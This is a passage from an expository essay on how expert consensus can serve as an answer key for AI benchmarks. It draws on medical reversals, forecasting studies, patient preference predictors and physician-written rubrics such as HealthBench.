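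On stock prices, telling people the experts' consensus moved them away from it. Sapienza and Zingales conclude that experts' superior knowledge does not explain the gap between experts and the public. The experiment does not establish this, because participants heard the experts' verdict without the reasons for it. Someone who misunderstands stock prices and also distrusts economists would answer as these households did. The experiment does show that announcing a consensus is a poor way to change minds, though it covered only three statements.

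Giving people facts is a better way to test how knowledge affects opinion. In a 2001 study, Martin Gilens told some Americans that crime had been falling or that foreign aid takes up less than 1% of the federal budget. The first fact reduced support for more prison spending, and the second reduced support for cutting aid. Ignorance of those facts must have caused some of the original opinions. Any difference of opinion that remains once everyone has the facts must have another cause or come from facts the researcher didn't mention.

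Sapienza and Zingales have stronger evidence about trust. Seventy percent of households expected car standards to raise car prices, so most understood the cost of the option they preferred. Only 17% of the standards' supporters said they would switch to a gasoline tax if the government promised to lower their other taxes to compensate. Of the rest, 51% said they didn't trust the government to return the money, and 14% said they didn't trust experts. The economists had probably assumed a fair rebate that many households didn't expect.

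Survey answers can reflect self-interest. Sapienza and Zingales asked people who said NAFTA had made the average citizen worse off why they thought so, and 20% answered that they were personally worse off. Experts have interests too. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of AI experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in the private sector. The private-sector experts may have learned something from working in business, so the difference doesn't prove bias, but it gives a developer a reason to recruit from both groups.

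Some of the gap between economists and households may come from different readings of the question. Among economists, 92% agreed that the stimulus lowered unemployment and 53% agreed that it was worth its cost, while households gave nearly the same answer to both. Taken literally, the statement about unemployment is true if $800 billion created a single extra job. Sapienza and Zingales suggest that economists answered the literal question, while households judged whether the stimulus was a good idea.

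The two groups received different wording. Sapienza and Zingales print both versions in *Economic Experts vs. Average Americans*, the online appendix to their paper. The economists judged a plan to abolish the tax deduction for mortgage and other personal interest while lowering tax rates so that each income group would pay the same as before. The households heard only that "eliminating tax deductions on mortgages would lead to better financing decisions", so a homeowner who expected a higher tax bill was judging a different plan. Of the economists, 89% agreed, compared with 36% of the households. The households' statement about stock prices also left out the exception for inside information that the economists' version included. The simpler wording made the statements easier to follow, but an unknown part of the 35-point average gap reflects the wording rather than disagreement.

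Sacher and colleagues found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and that this correlation was very similar among Anthropic staff and US workers. The two groups seem to share a view of how AI affects employment and to differ mainly about how capable it will become. Among comparisons of doctors and patients, Devereaux's design isolates values most directly, because it gave both groups the same risks so that only their willingness to accept them could vary. However, the doctors had seen real strokes and bleeds, which no description can fully convey.

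### What each cause implies for an answer key

When a gap comes from a difference in knowledge, the key should use the experts' answer, provided that their expertise covers the question. If the woman thinks her beta-blocker has no effect on her risk of a stroke and cardiologists disagree, the key should follow the cardiologists.

If experts and users have read a question differently, the developer should rewrite it and ask it again before adding either group's answer to the answer key. A small pilot in which people explain the question in their own words would catch many such cases.

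A gap in trust often means the experts' answer is correct only under a condition they didn't state. "Ask your doctor about a lower dose" is good advice if the woman can get an appointment and her doctor listens. If her last three requests went nowhere, her doubts are evidence about her situation, and the answer key should reward a reply that takes them into account. If she distrusts all doctors because of a false rumor, the gap is one of knowledge rather than trust.

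Self-interest counts differently for experts and patients. A cardiologist's income from a procedure has no place in a judgment about what is good for the patient, so developers should exclude or at least disclose it. But the woman's stake in her own energy is part of what is being judged, so it can't be a reason to exclude her testimony. On a question of public policy, her interest would be only one among many.

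When experts and patients disagree about a patient's own trade-offs, expertise doesn't make the panel's answer correct. An answer key that marks "keep taking the drug" as correct because of how doctors weigh strokes against tiredness would replace the patient's values with theirs. A developer can instead have experts check that a reply states the risks accurately, then award points for asking what she is willing to give up or for using what she has already said. If a reply ignores that she told the chatbot she no longer visits her grandchildren, it should lose points even if every cardiologist on the panel would have made the choice it recommends.

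## The record of expert consensus being reversed

Experts can check whether a chatbot has stated a drug's risks correctly only if they are right about those risks, and sometimes a whole profession has been wrong. A consensus reversal occurs when experts replace an accepted position with a contrary one. Famous reversals are a poor guide to how often this happens, because they are famous for the experts' mistake, so systematic counts are a better place to start.

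### Counts and their denominators

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed every original article that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested an established practice. The practice did no better than a lesser treatment in 146 articles (40%), a result the paper calls a medical reversal. It did better in 138 (38%), and the remaining 79 were inconclusive.

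Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, searched more widely and listed 396 medical reversals. That number looks small or large depending on the denominator:

| Denominator | Number | Share that were reversals |
|---|---|---|
| All original articles | 7,036 | 6% |
| Randomized trials of a medical practice | 3,017 | 13% |
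| Randomized trials of an established practice | 1,644 | 24% |

The 24% figure is the most relevant here, because a trial of a new treatment can't reverse an old one. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* counts 64 reversals in 495 trials from leading cancer journals, which is 13% by the same calculation.

These percentages don't measure the chance that a randomly chosen medical consensus is false, because researchers test the practices they doubt. They don't run trials to find out whether insulin helps people with type 1 diabetes. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 accepted practices are worthless, and researchers test 60 of the worthless ones and 90 of the 900 sound ones. They would reverse 40% of the practices they tested, although only 10% of all the practices are worthless. Journal editors may add to the distortion by preferring surprising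 results.

*Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* describes a review of 158 intensive care practices. Researchers had tried to reproduce the original result for only 66 of them, and 56% of those, or about 37, showed inconsistent effects. The share of all 158 with inconsistent effects could therefore be anywhere from 23%, if attempts to reproduce the other 92 all succeeded, to 82%, if they all failed.

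A medical reversal also does not always overturn a consensus. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if a guideline recommended it or if they could show that people used it outside trials. Their list includes wearable fitness trackers for weight loss, which were popular but hardly a settled medical position. Systematic reviews, which pool the studies on a question, confirmed 53% of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive on 28%, and the rest had no review.

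Another approach is to track whether recommendations last. The American College of Cardiology (2014) summarizes a study in which Mark Neuman and colleagues followed 619 recommendations of the strongest class from 11 American heart guidelines. In the next versions, the guideline writers kept 80.0%, weakened or reversed 9.2%, and left out 10.8%. They kept 90.5% of recommendations supported by several randomized trials, but only 73.7% of those based on opinion. This difference matters because recommendations based on opinion are common. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines* reports that 46% of recommendations from 2013 to 2024 were in the category for expert opinion.

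The cardiology figures cover strong recommendations in one specialty and record what the next committee wrote. A committee may omit correct advice because it has become too obvious to print, or keep wrong advice because nobody has tested it. The number of reversals also depends on how they are defined. Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, found only 11 reversals in 129 guidelines that had gone through at least two versions. They counted a reversal only if the newer version advised against the old practice and recommended nothing in its place. They also counted guidelines rather than the recommendations in them, so the result can't be compared with the 9.2% for cardiology.

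Recommendations based on opinion sometimes last longer than those based on evidence. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,182 recommendations that NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, kept under continuous review during the pandemic. Those based on committee consensus lasted a median of 739 days before being updated or withdrawn, compared with 321 days for those based on quantitative evidence. Many of the consensus recommendations concerned how to organize services, but the pattern also held among treatment recommendations (354 days against 205). This is probably because new drug trials kept appearing, while few people were testing the other recommendations. A recommendation's long survival is therefore weak evidence that it is correct, unless someone has tried to prove it wrong.

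*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Kaveh Shojania and colleagues, 2007) examined 100 high-quality reviews for signals that they needed updating. A signal could be a result that gained or lost statistical significance, a change of at least 50% in the size of an effect, or new information about harm. The median time to a signal was 5.5 years, but 23% of the reviews had one within two years, and 7% already had one on the day of publication. These figures cover only reviews good enough for a digest aimed at doctors, and a review that needs revision may still have the right main conclusion.

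### Hormone therapy after menopause

In 1992 the American College of Physicians advised doctors to discuss preventive hormone therapy with all postmenopausal women, and said that women with heart disease or at high risk of it were likely to benefit. The advice relied on observational studies, which compare people who chose a treatment with people who did not. Taken together, these studies suggested that women on estrogen had about 35% less coronary heart disease. By the end of the decade, hormones were among the most commonly prescribed drugs in the United States.

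The Women's Health Initiative tested the idea by randomly assigning women to hormones or a placebo. Investigators stopped the trial of estrogen plus progestin in 2002. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, there were about seven more coronary events, eight more strokes and eight more invasive breast cancers than on placebo, but five fewer hip fractures. They stopped the trial of estrogen alone in 2004 because the treatment raised the risk of stroke and did not protect the heart. The women who had chosen hormones in the earlier studies were already healthier and richer, which probably explains much of their apparent protection. The decisive result came ten years after the 1992 advice, although a smaller trial in women with heart disease had found no overall benefit in 1998.

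In 2003, the US drug regulator, the FDA, began adding warnings to all these products, including for women who took them for hot flashes (FDA, 2025). But the women in the trials were 63 on average, while most women who start hormones for hot flashes are between 45 and 55. After reviewing later analyses of the younger participants, the FDA asked manufacturers in November 2025 to remove heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a US drug label. It also dropped the advice to use the lowest effective dose for the shortest time.

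EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) reports that the FDA had approved new labels for nine products by October 30, 2026. Warnings about heart disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere in the prescribing information. Estrogen-only drugs that act on the whole body keep a boxed warning about cancer of the uterine lining. Their new labels also suggest considering treatment for moderate to severe hot flashes in women under 60 or within ten years of menopause.

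The main US association of obstetricians and gynecologists updated its guideline in the same month. *Is Hormone Therapy Right For Your Menopause Symptoms?* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reports that the guideline makes hormones a first choice for hot flashes and night sweats. A co-author told NPR's *Hot flashes, night sweats, insomnia* (2026) that the safety of hormones is now "well-established". EconoTimes reports that Reshma Ramachandran, a health researcher at Yale, warned that broad changes to the labels could make harms less visible to women who have had hormone-sensitive cancers. It also notes that the FDA did not convene an advisory committee.

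Expert opinion on whether healthy older women should take hormones to prevent heart disease has changed once, from yes to no. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force still advised against using them to prevent chronic disease. The later shift back in favor of hormones concerned a different question. Experts had mistakenly applied results from women in their sixties to women of 50 with severe symptoms, and have since corrected this. The FDA now says that randomized studies show fewer deaths among women who start within ten years of menopause, whereas a 2015 review that Herrera-Perez and colleagues quote found no effect on deaths. Both can be true, because an average over women of all ages can hide a benefit for the younger ones. An answer key for whether hormone therapy is "good for menopausal women" will need correcting far more often than one for a question that states the woman's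 age and her reason for taking it.

### Peanuts in infancy

In 1998 the British government advised families with a history of allergy to keep peanuts away from children until the age of three. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice for high-risk children in 2000. The reasoning was that a child can't become allergic to a food without being exposed to it, and that an infant's immature gut might let more of the allergen through. There was almost no direct evidence on peanuts.

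Peanut allergy in American and British children kept rising. In 2008 the Academy withdrew its advice because the evidence did not support it. That year, George Du Toit and colleagues reported that 1.85% of Jewish schoolchildren in Britain were allergic to peanuts, compared with 0.17% in Israel, where babies commonly eat a peanut snack. The two groups had similar ancestry but could have differed in many other ways, so the team ran a trial.

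"Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy" (2015) reported on 640 infants aged 4 to 11 months with severe eczema, egg allergy or both, who were randomly assigned to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until the age of five. Among children whose skin test for peanut was negative at the start, 13.7% of those who avoided peanut became allergic, compared with 1.9% of those who ate it. Among children who had reacted slightly to the test, 35.3% of those who avoided peanut became allergic, compared with 10.6% of those who ate it. In January 2017, American guidelines recommended introducing peanut to the highest-risk infants as early as four to six months. The official advice had taken 17 years to reverse. Parents who carefully followed the old advice to avoid peanut had probably raised their children's risk of becoming allergic to it.

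### Infants' sleeping position

From the late 1950s, Benjamin Spock advised parents in his best-selling baby manual to put infants to sleep on their fronts. He feared that a baby who vomited while lying face up would choke. Many pediatricians agreed, and the practice gained support from hospitals, where premature babies with breathing problems often did better face down. No one had shown that front sleeping was safer for healthy babies at home.

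Books recommended putting infants to sleep on their fronts until the late 1980s, despite contrary evidence from studies that compared infants who had died suddenly in their sleep with infants who had not. In 2005 Ruth Gilbert and colleagues pooled these studies in order of publication. Using only those available by 1970, they found that front sleeping roughly tripled the odds of sudden infant death compared with back sleeping (odds ratio 2.93, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). Nobody had pooled the results at the time. After larger studies in Europe and New Zealand, Britain began a national campaign for back sleeping in 1991, and the United States followed in 1994. Sudden infant deaths fell by more than half in both countries.

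The delay was about two decades. Gilbert's team estimated that acting on the evidence from 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in Britain and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia. The estimate assumes parents would have followed the advice as readily in 1970 as they did in 1991. Even if the true number were half as large, the error would be among the most harmful in the history of medical advice.

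### Homosexuality and the psychiatric manual

The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in the first two editions of its diagnostic manual, in 1952 and 1968. The supporting evidence came mainly from psychoanalysts' reports on their own patients. In a well-known 1962 study, Irving Bieber and colleagues compared 106 homosexual men with 100 heterosexual men, all in psychoanalysis, and attributed homosexuality to disturbed relationships with parents. Because all the men had sought treatment, the study could not show how gay men in general were doing.

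The psychologist Evelyn Hooker had already studied men who were not patients. In 1957 she published the results of personality tests on 30 homosexual and 30 heterosexual men, matched for age, intelligence and education. Experts who read the tests without knowing each man's sexual orientation rated the two groups as equally well adjusted and could not tell them apart better than chance.

Another 16 years passed before the manual changed. Gay activists disrupted the association's meetings from 1970. In 1972 a gay psychiatrist, John Fryer, addressed his colleagues in a mask because he feared for his career. Robert Spitzer, who worked on the manual's revision, proposed counting a condition as a disorder only if it regularly caused distress or impaired social functioning. Many gay people met neither criterion. In December 1973 the association's board voted to remove homosexuality from the manual,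 though it kept a diagnosis for people distressed by their orientation. Opponents forced a membership ballot in 1974, and 58% of those who voted backed the board.

Neither side would have met a 75% threshold for consensus. The vote also did not mean that the profession had changed its mind, since in a magazine's survey a few years later, 69% of the first 2,500 psychiatrists to reply still considered homosexuality usually a "pathological adaptation". An answer key based on the manual would have contradicted one based on a poll of psychiatrists.

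### Better data and changed values

We can test whether new data alone explains a reversal by asking whether someone with the old values would have changed their mind after seeing it. A parent who withheld peanuts in 2000 to prevent an allergy would have served them in 2017 for the same reason. The change in infant sleep advice also required no change in values, since everybody already wanted infants to survive. The 2002 reversal on hormones and heart disease did not require one either.

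The 1973 decision was different because it depended on values as well as data. Hooker's data refuted the claim that gay men were generally maladjusted, but a psychoanalyst who regarded heterosexuality as the goal of healthy development could accept all her results and still call homosexuality a disorder. Her results could not settle whether a harmless departure from the norm is an illness. Spitzer answered that question by making distress and impairment the test of a disorder, and under his definition findings like Hooker's became decisive.

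The FDA's reasons for recently changing hormone labels were also mixed. It had new analyses of younger women, but it also gave more weight to how badly hot flashes can affect a woman's life and to the many women who might benefit but go untreated. Critics gave more weight to harms that a patient might overlook. Advice on what age to start breast screening has changed for similarly mixed reasons.

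When better data overturn an expert consensus, the consensus was wrong by the experts' own standards, and they could in principle have found the error sooner. A reversal caused by a change in values is harder to anticipate. More trials would not help experts foresee it, but including the people whose lives they are judging on the panel might.

### Consensuses that lasted

Much of what experts agree on never gets reversed. In 1950 research teams in Britain and the United States reported that lung cancer patients were far more likely to smoke than other patients. The Royal College of Physicians in London concluded in 1962 that smoking causes lung cancer, and the US surgeon general did so in 1964. Decades of further research have strengthened that conclusion.

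The evidence on smoking was observational, like the evidence for hormones, because nobody ran a trial that assigned people to smoke for life. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that some inherited trait might cause both smoking and cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers, so a trait that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. No one knew of any such trait. Women who took hormones had 0.65 times the heart disease risk of other women. A cause of heart disease about 1.5 times (1/0.65) as common among women who didn't take hormones could have been enough to explain that difference, and poverty or poor health might easily have been that much more common among them. Several independent kinds of evidence also supported the smoking claim, including animal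 experiments and the lower risk of people who had quit.

Peter Vickers, who led the ten-second survey of scientists on COVID-19, argues in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022) that we can recognize claims that will last as long as science does. He advises people to look at the scientific community rather than judge the evidence themselves. A claim is future-proof, in his view, if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it an established fact and their community is large, international and diverse. He maintains that no claim meeting these conditions has ever been overturned.

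All four of the reversed positions seem to fail his test, though for different reasons:

| Position | Would 95% have called it a fact? | Large, international and diverse community? |
|---|---|---|
| Hormones prevent heart disease | Probably not, since researchers were running large trials to find out | Yes |
| Avoiding peanuts prevents allergy | No, the advice was openly precautionary | Few researchers had studied the question |
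| Front sleeping is safer | Unclear, many doctors took it for granted | Many doctors, but few had studied it |
| Homosexuality is a disorder | Possibly, among American psychiatrists in the 1950s | No, openly gay psychiatrists risked their careers |

This result supports Vickers, but less strongly than it appears to. Nobody polled the experts at the time, and with hindsight it is easy to find signs of doubt or a group that was left out. For homosexuality, the argument relies heavily on the diversity requirement, and a psychiatrist in 1955 might have believed that the profession was diverse enough. The criteria would be more convincing if researchers used them to select claims today and later checked which ones survived.

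The test is also much stricter than any rule developers use for answer keys. Eight votes on a panel of nine is only 89% agreement, and even a unanimous panel of nine is not a large community. "High blood pressure raises the risk of a stroke" would probably pass, but "This woman should stay on her beta-blocker" would not, because it is advice about one person and includes a trade-off that few scientists would call a fact. Even the consensus on smoking does not establish that an 85-year-old who loves her evening cigarette would be better off without it.

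### The shelf life of an answer key

Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's remaining valid answers lapse each year. This rate is illustrative, not a measurement. The share still current after *t* years is then

share current = (1 − 0.05)ᵗ

About 23% of the answers are out of date after five years, 40% after ten, and half after about 13.5.

The heart guidelines suggest that the rate is not absurd. According to the *2016 AHA/ACC Guideline on the Management of Patients With Lower Extremity Peripheral Artery Disease* (2016), the American heart associations generally publish full revisions every five years. If Neuman's guidelines had all followed that schedule, losing 20% of the recommendations would mean losing 4.4% a year. But some of the omitted recommendations were surely still correct, and individual guidelines kept from 15% to 94% of their recommendations. A single rate is also too simple for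 a benchmark that mixes topics. NICE's pandemic recommendations on drugs had a median life of 335 days, compared with 775 days for other treatments, so questions about new drugs may expire while questions about rehabilitation are still valid.

An outdated answer key can blur the scores or, worse, reverse a ranking. Suppose that after five years the answers to 226 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions are out of date. System A gives the currently correct answer 90% of the time. System B learned from old textbooks and gives the original answer 85% of the time.

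| | Score on the original key | Score on an updated key |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 72% | 90% |
| System B | 85% | 69% |

A developer who used the original key would release the worse adviser. If the developer also trained the system on those scores, it would learn to give the old answers.

Grading against expert consensus would most penalize a system that recognized a reversal early. A system built in 1975 that pooled the studies on sudden infant death would have recommended laying babies on their backs. Graders using pediatricians' advice as the answer key would have marked that recommendation wrong for more than a decade. In early 2015, a system that used the new peanut trial to recommend peanut for high-risk infants could also have lost points, because official guidelines no longer advised avoiding peanut but did not yet recommend introducing it early.

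Rewarding a system for following every new trial wouldn't solve the problem, because many intensive care results did not hold up when researchers repeated the work. A good reply at the time would have told parents what the guidelines said, explained that a large new trial had found that eating peanut early prevented most peanut allergies in high-risk infants, and suggested asking a doctor before giving peanut to a baby with severe eczema. A rubric can give points for each of these, unlike an answer key with one correct label.

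### Dated and versioned answer keys

A developer can limit the damage from reversals by numbering versions of the answer key and recording every change. Each answer would include the dates of the experts' judgment and their last search for evidence, the kind of evidence behind it and the patients it applies to. When an answer changes, the developer would also record the reason. A new trial, a new view of what matters and a new set of panelists are very different reasons, as the reconstituted US vaccine committee's vote on hepatitis B vaccine showed.

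For the invented woman, the answer key's date could affect which advice earns points. In 2006 British guidelines stopped recommending beta-blockers as a routine early treatment for high blood pressure, after trials in which they prevented fewer strokes than other drugs. A chatbot that suggested asking about another drug might have lost points under a British key from 2005 and gained them under one from 2007. A developer who kept both keys could see that the standard had changed while the chatbot's advice stayed the same.

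Old versions of the key also keep scores comparable over time. If a system scores 80% one year and its successor scores 84% on a revised key, the difference may come from the revision. Developers can check by saving the first system's replies and regrading them with the new key. If a reply contradicts the key but cites evidence newer than the key's answer, developers can also send it to a human reviewer instead of failing it automatically. The developer corrects the key if the reviewer finds the evidence sound, but a reply with a false or weak citation still fails.

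NICE's pandemic guidelines show that frequent revision is feasible but takes a lot of work. Staff searched for new evidence every week, kept a rolling panel of experts on call, and published each update an average of 29 days after the event that triggered it. Few benchmark makers could do this for every question, but they could review drug questions often and more stable ones every few years.

Versioning an answer key doesn't correct errors that nobody looks for. A key on infants' sleeping position could have been reissued every month from 1970 to the late 1980s and been wrong each time, because no one had put together the relevant studies, which were already in print. Reviewers therefore need to spend part of their time searching for evidence against answers that no expert disputes, starting with those where a mistake would do the most harm.

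## Expert judgment checked against outcomes and against stronger models

A developer can learn that experts are wrong before their consensus reverses. If the experts have made a forecast, the developer can compare it with what happens. If a capable AI model disagrees with them, someone can try to find out which is wrong, though this is much easier in some subjects than in others.

### Forecasts of what changes people's behavior

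Advice about habits usually depends on a forecast. For example, a chatbot's advice that a user reward herself for each trip to the gym depends on rewards getting her there. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) tested how well academics make such forecasts. Nearly 10,000 online workers spent ten minutes alternately pressing two keys, under 18 schemes of pay or encouragement. The researchers showed 208 economists and psychologists the results of three schemes and asked them to predict how many points workers scored under the other 15.

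The experts' average forecast correlated with the results at 0.77 and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Averaging just five experts' forecasts helped a lot. Academic rank, citations and experience with the topic did not improve accuracy, although the experts had expected highly cited colleagues to do better. A record of accurate forecasts predicted accuracy better, at least among students. The fifth of undergraduates and PhD students whom the researchers selected mainly on evidence of past accuracy beat the experts by 15%.

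Experts' forecasts came closer to the actual number of points than lay people's did, but lay people were better at predicting which schemes would work better than others. The average forecast of 762 online workers had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.83 for the experts. An answer key that marks one piece of advice as better than another needs only the ranking, so in this case a lay panel would have worked at least as well as the experts.

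A high correlation can also coexist with a bias that the experts share. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, reanalyzed this study and four others, and found that the forecasters consistently expected behavioral science to work better than it did:

| What the experts forecast | Average forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost when workers are paid two weeks late | 71 | 25 |
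| Extra gym visits per week from an exercise program | 2.5 | About 0.17 |
| Extra people per 100 who do what a "nudge" encourages | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Chance that a published psychology result replicates | 54% | 32% |

The gym figures come from a 2021 experiment with 61,293 members of an American fitness chain, which Milkman, Gromet and colleagues report in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*. Small teams of scientists designed 54 four-week programs of messages and rewards. Of these, 45% significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%, but only 8% had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. The researchers also asked outsiders to forecast the effects, and the forecasts failed to identify the best programs.

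Bowen calculates that the 90 behavioral science practitioners who took part overestimated the effect of every program they judged. Predicting no effect for any program would have been far more accurate. Professors and lay people did no better. *Megastudy scepticism* (Collins, 2022) lists the forecasts for four programs that told people how much other Americans exercise. These programs added an average of 0.14 visits a week, but practitioners had expected 2.5, professors 3.1 and lay people 3.6.

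Collins doubts that the experiment shows experts can't rank such programs. Each forecaster judged only three of them, so each program received about five forecasts from practitioners, nine from professors and 17 from lay people. Most of the programs also had effects too similar for even the experiment to distinguish. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect the finding that everyone was much too optimistic. In a later experiment with 22 text messages about flu vaccination, where forecasters saw all the messages, lay people's predictions correlated with the results at 0.6, while the predictions of the scientists who had written the messages did not correlate with the results. It is less clear how far off the scientists were, because Bowen says they expected 4.5 extra vaccinations per hundred people when the messages produced 2.1, whereas Collins says they underestimated the increase by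 about a quarter.

A panel of behavioral scientists could agree that a tip will get a user to the gym two more times a week and be wrong by a factor of ten. Test questions like those in Cooke's classical model would expose such errors.

### What a patient would choose

When advice depends on what a person wants, the natural way to check it is to ask the person. Researchers have tested relatives most thoroughly, because doctors turn to them when a patient is too ill to decide. Under the "substituted judgment" standard, these surrogates are supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

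*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, covered 16 studies and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in hypothetical situations, and the surrogates separately predicted their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had picked them or had discussed treatment wishes with them beforehand. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that several studies found physicians even less accurate than surrogates. Doctors in the breast cancer surveys also badly misjudged what their patients cared about.

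Agreement varies widely around the average. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a range of 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%, and includes a 1994 study in which earlier discussion did go with better predictions. A high percentage can also show very little about surrogates' judgment when most patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a stroke-treatment experiment with the same main title as the 2006 review, found that surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug. Kappa was only 0.18, because nearly everyone wanted it. Predicting "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time.

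Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tried a rule of this kind on harder questions. They used opinion polls to predict that any American patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise not want it. Without using any information about the individual, the rule matched patients' choices in 78.5% of cases, about as often as surrogates did in the same scenarios (78.4%). Both figures are probably too high, since the scenarios that could be compared were easier than average and the researchers had to interpret vague phrases such as "unlikely to recover".

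### Patient preference predictors

That result helped inspire the patient preference predictor, a statistical model that estimates what an incapacitated patient would choose. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed it in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, values and treatment wishes, then predict a patient's choice from the answers of similar people. A more recent version, the personalized predictor, would fine-tune a language model on the patient's own records and writing.

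Developers can score such a system without a panel. If it predicts that the 68-year-old woman would accept her tiredness in exchange for fewer strokes, she can say whether the prediction is right.

So far there are more arguments about these systems than results. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of models that predict what patients later report about their own health, found poor to moderate performance. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that research has yet to show whether AI predicts patients' preferences better or worse than surrogates do. It also describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, which understates the 68% in the 2006 review but roughly matches the stroke experiment.

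Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma for the personalized version. If a patient's messages contain evidence of what they wanted, doctors and relatives can read the messages themselves, with the context intact. If they contain none, the model will produce a plausible answer based at best on what similar people want. The first half is convincing where someone has written "never put me on a ventilator", since a tool that finds and quotes that sentence would be more useful than one that imitates its author. The second half is less convincing, because a thousand messages might contain many weak clues that no relative could combine, and researchers can test whether a model could.

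Other objections apply even to an accurate predictor. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of cultural differences and historical mistrust. A model trained on those records could predict choices correctly and still treat the effects of mistrust as settled values.

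The patient's own answer can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review that found about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences in unexpected ways. A model could reproduce everything a patient said at 70 and be wrong about what the same person wants at 75. Once the patient can no longer communicate, nobody can check whether the model is right. Tests therefore use hypothetical choices by people who are well enough to answer, and those people may not foresee how illness will change them.

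A patient's predicted choice can also differ from the patient's interest. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of using a patient preference predictor, though they wanted to keep control over the decision. The other five said they would not use one because they had decided according to what was best for the patient, not what the patient would have chosen. On a desire theory of well-being, what a patient would choose and what is best for the patient will often coincide, at least for informed choices, but on an objective list theory they can differ. Most people would see the difference in a patient who would refuse treatment because of a false belief about its side effects.

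### Good answers that did not help users

An AI system can give the answer experts agreed on without helping the person who asked. Andrew Bean, the first author of the review of 445 benchmarks, led a randomized study of this problem, published as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults short medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and how urgently to seek help, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in April or May 2024, and a control group used their normal sources, such as a search engine.

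| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People in the control group judged urgency about as well as those who used the model and were better at identifying conditions, naming a relevant one 47% of the time. Participants who used the model often left out symptoms it needed, which helps explain the result. In many conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition alongside wrong ones, but the participant did not pick it out.

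These models are two and a half years old, and newer systems may be better at asking for missing details. The comparison still shows a gap in benchmarks that grade replies to a complete written case. Bean's team also found that the models' scores on matching medical exam questions poorly predicted how well users did. Simulated users, played by another AI model, did not reproduce real people's results either. Rubric benchmarks such as HealthBench and VERA-MH do contain conversations, but most are simulated.

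Even this study measured only whether people reached the doctors' answer in an invented case, not whether their health improved. A full test of predictive validity would randomly assign people to systems with different benchmark scores and then track their health, money or mood. HealthBench, VERA-MH and MoReBench report no such test, so a higher score on any of them is not yet evidence that users end up better off.

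### When physicians stop improving the answers

An answer key can rank a worse system above a better one if the key is outdated or if the experts who wrote it are less accurate than the system it grades.

Physicians wrote the rubrics for OpenAI's HealthBench, and OpenAI also asked physicians to answer some of its conversations, either from scratch or by editing answers from AI models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that answers written without AI scored lowest. Physicians who edited answers from September 2024 models improved them. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 scored higher than the physicians' answers. According to OpenAI, physicians who edited those models' answers did not raise the scores. Models have advanced a great deal since then.

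The physicians may have had nothing left to add, or they may have made changes that the rubric could not measure. In the invented rubric for the woman on the beta-blocker, the first physician assigned 5 of the 32 available points to explaining that the drug lowers her risk of a stroke. If a doctor deleted that explanation because the patient already knew it, the deletion would lower the reply's score by about 16 percentage points, though the patient might find the shorter version easier to use. OpenAI also acknowledges that physicians don't normally write chat-style answers, so the test provides little evidence about how they treat patients in person.

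To tell which of the two readings is right, people would have to compare the edited and unedited answers without using the rubric. Patients could say which they understood better, or independent physicians could judge them without knowing which had been edited. If patients did better with the edited answers, the flat scores would reflect a weakness in the rubric rather than the limits of medical expertise.

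### Philosophers' rubrics and models' rubrics

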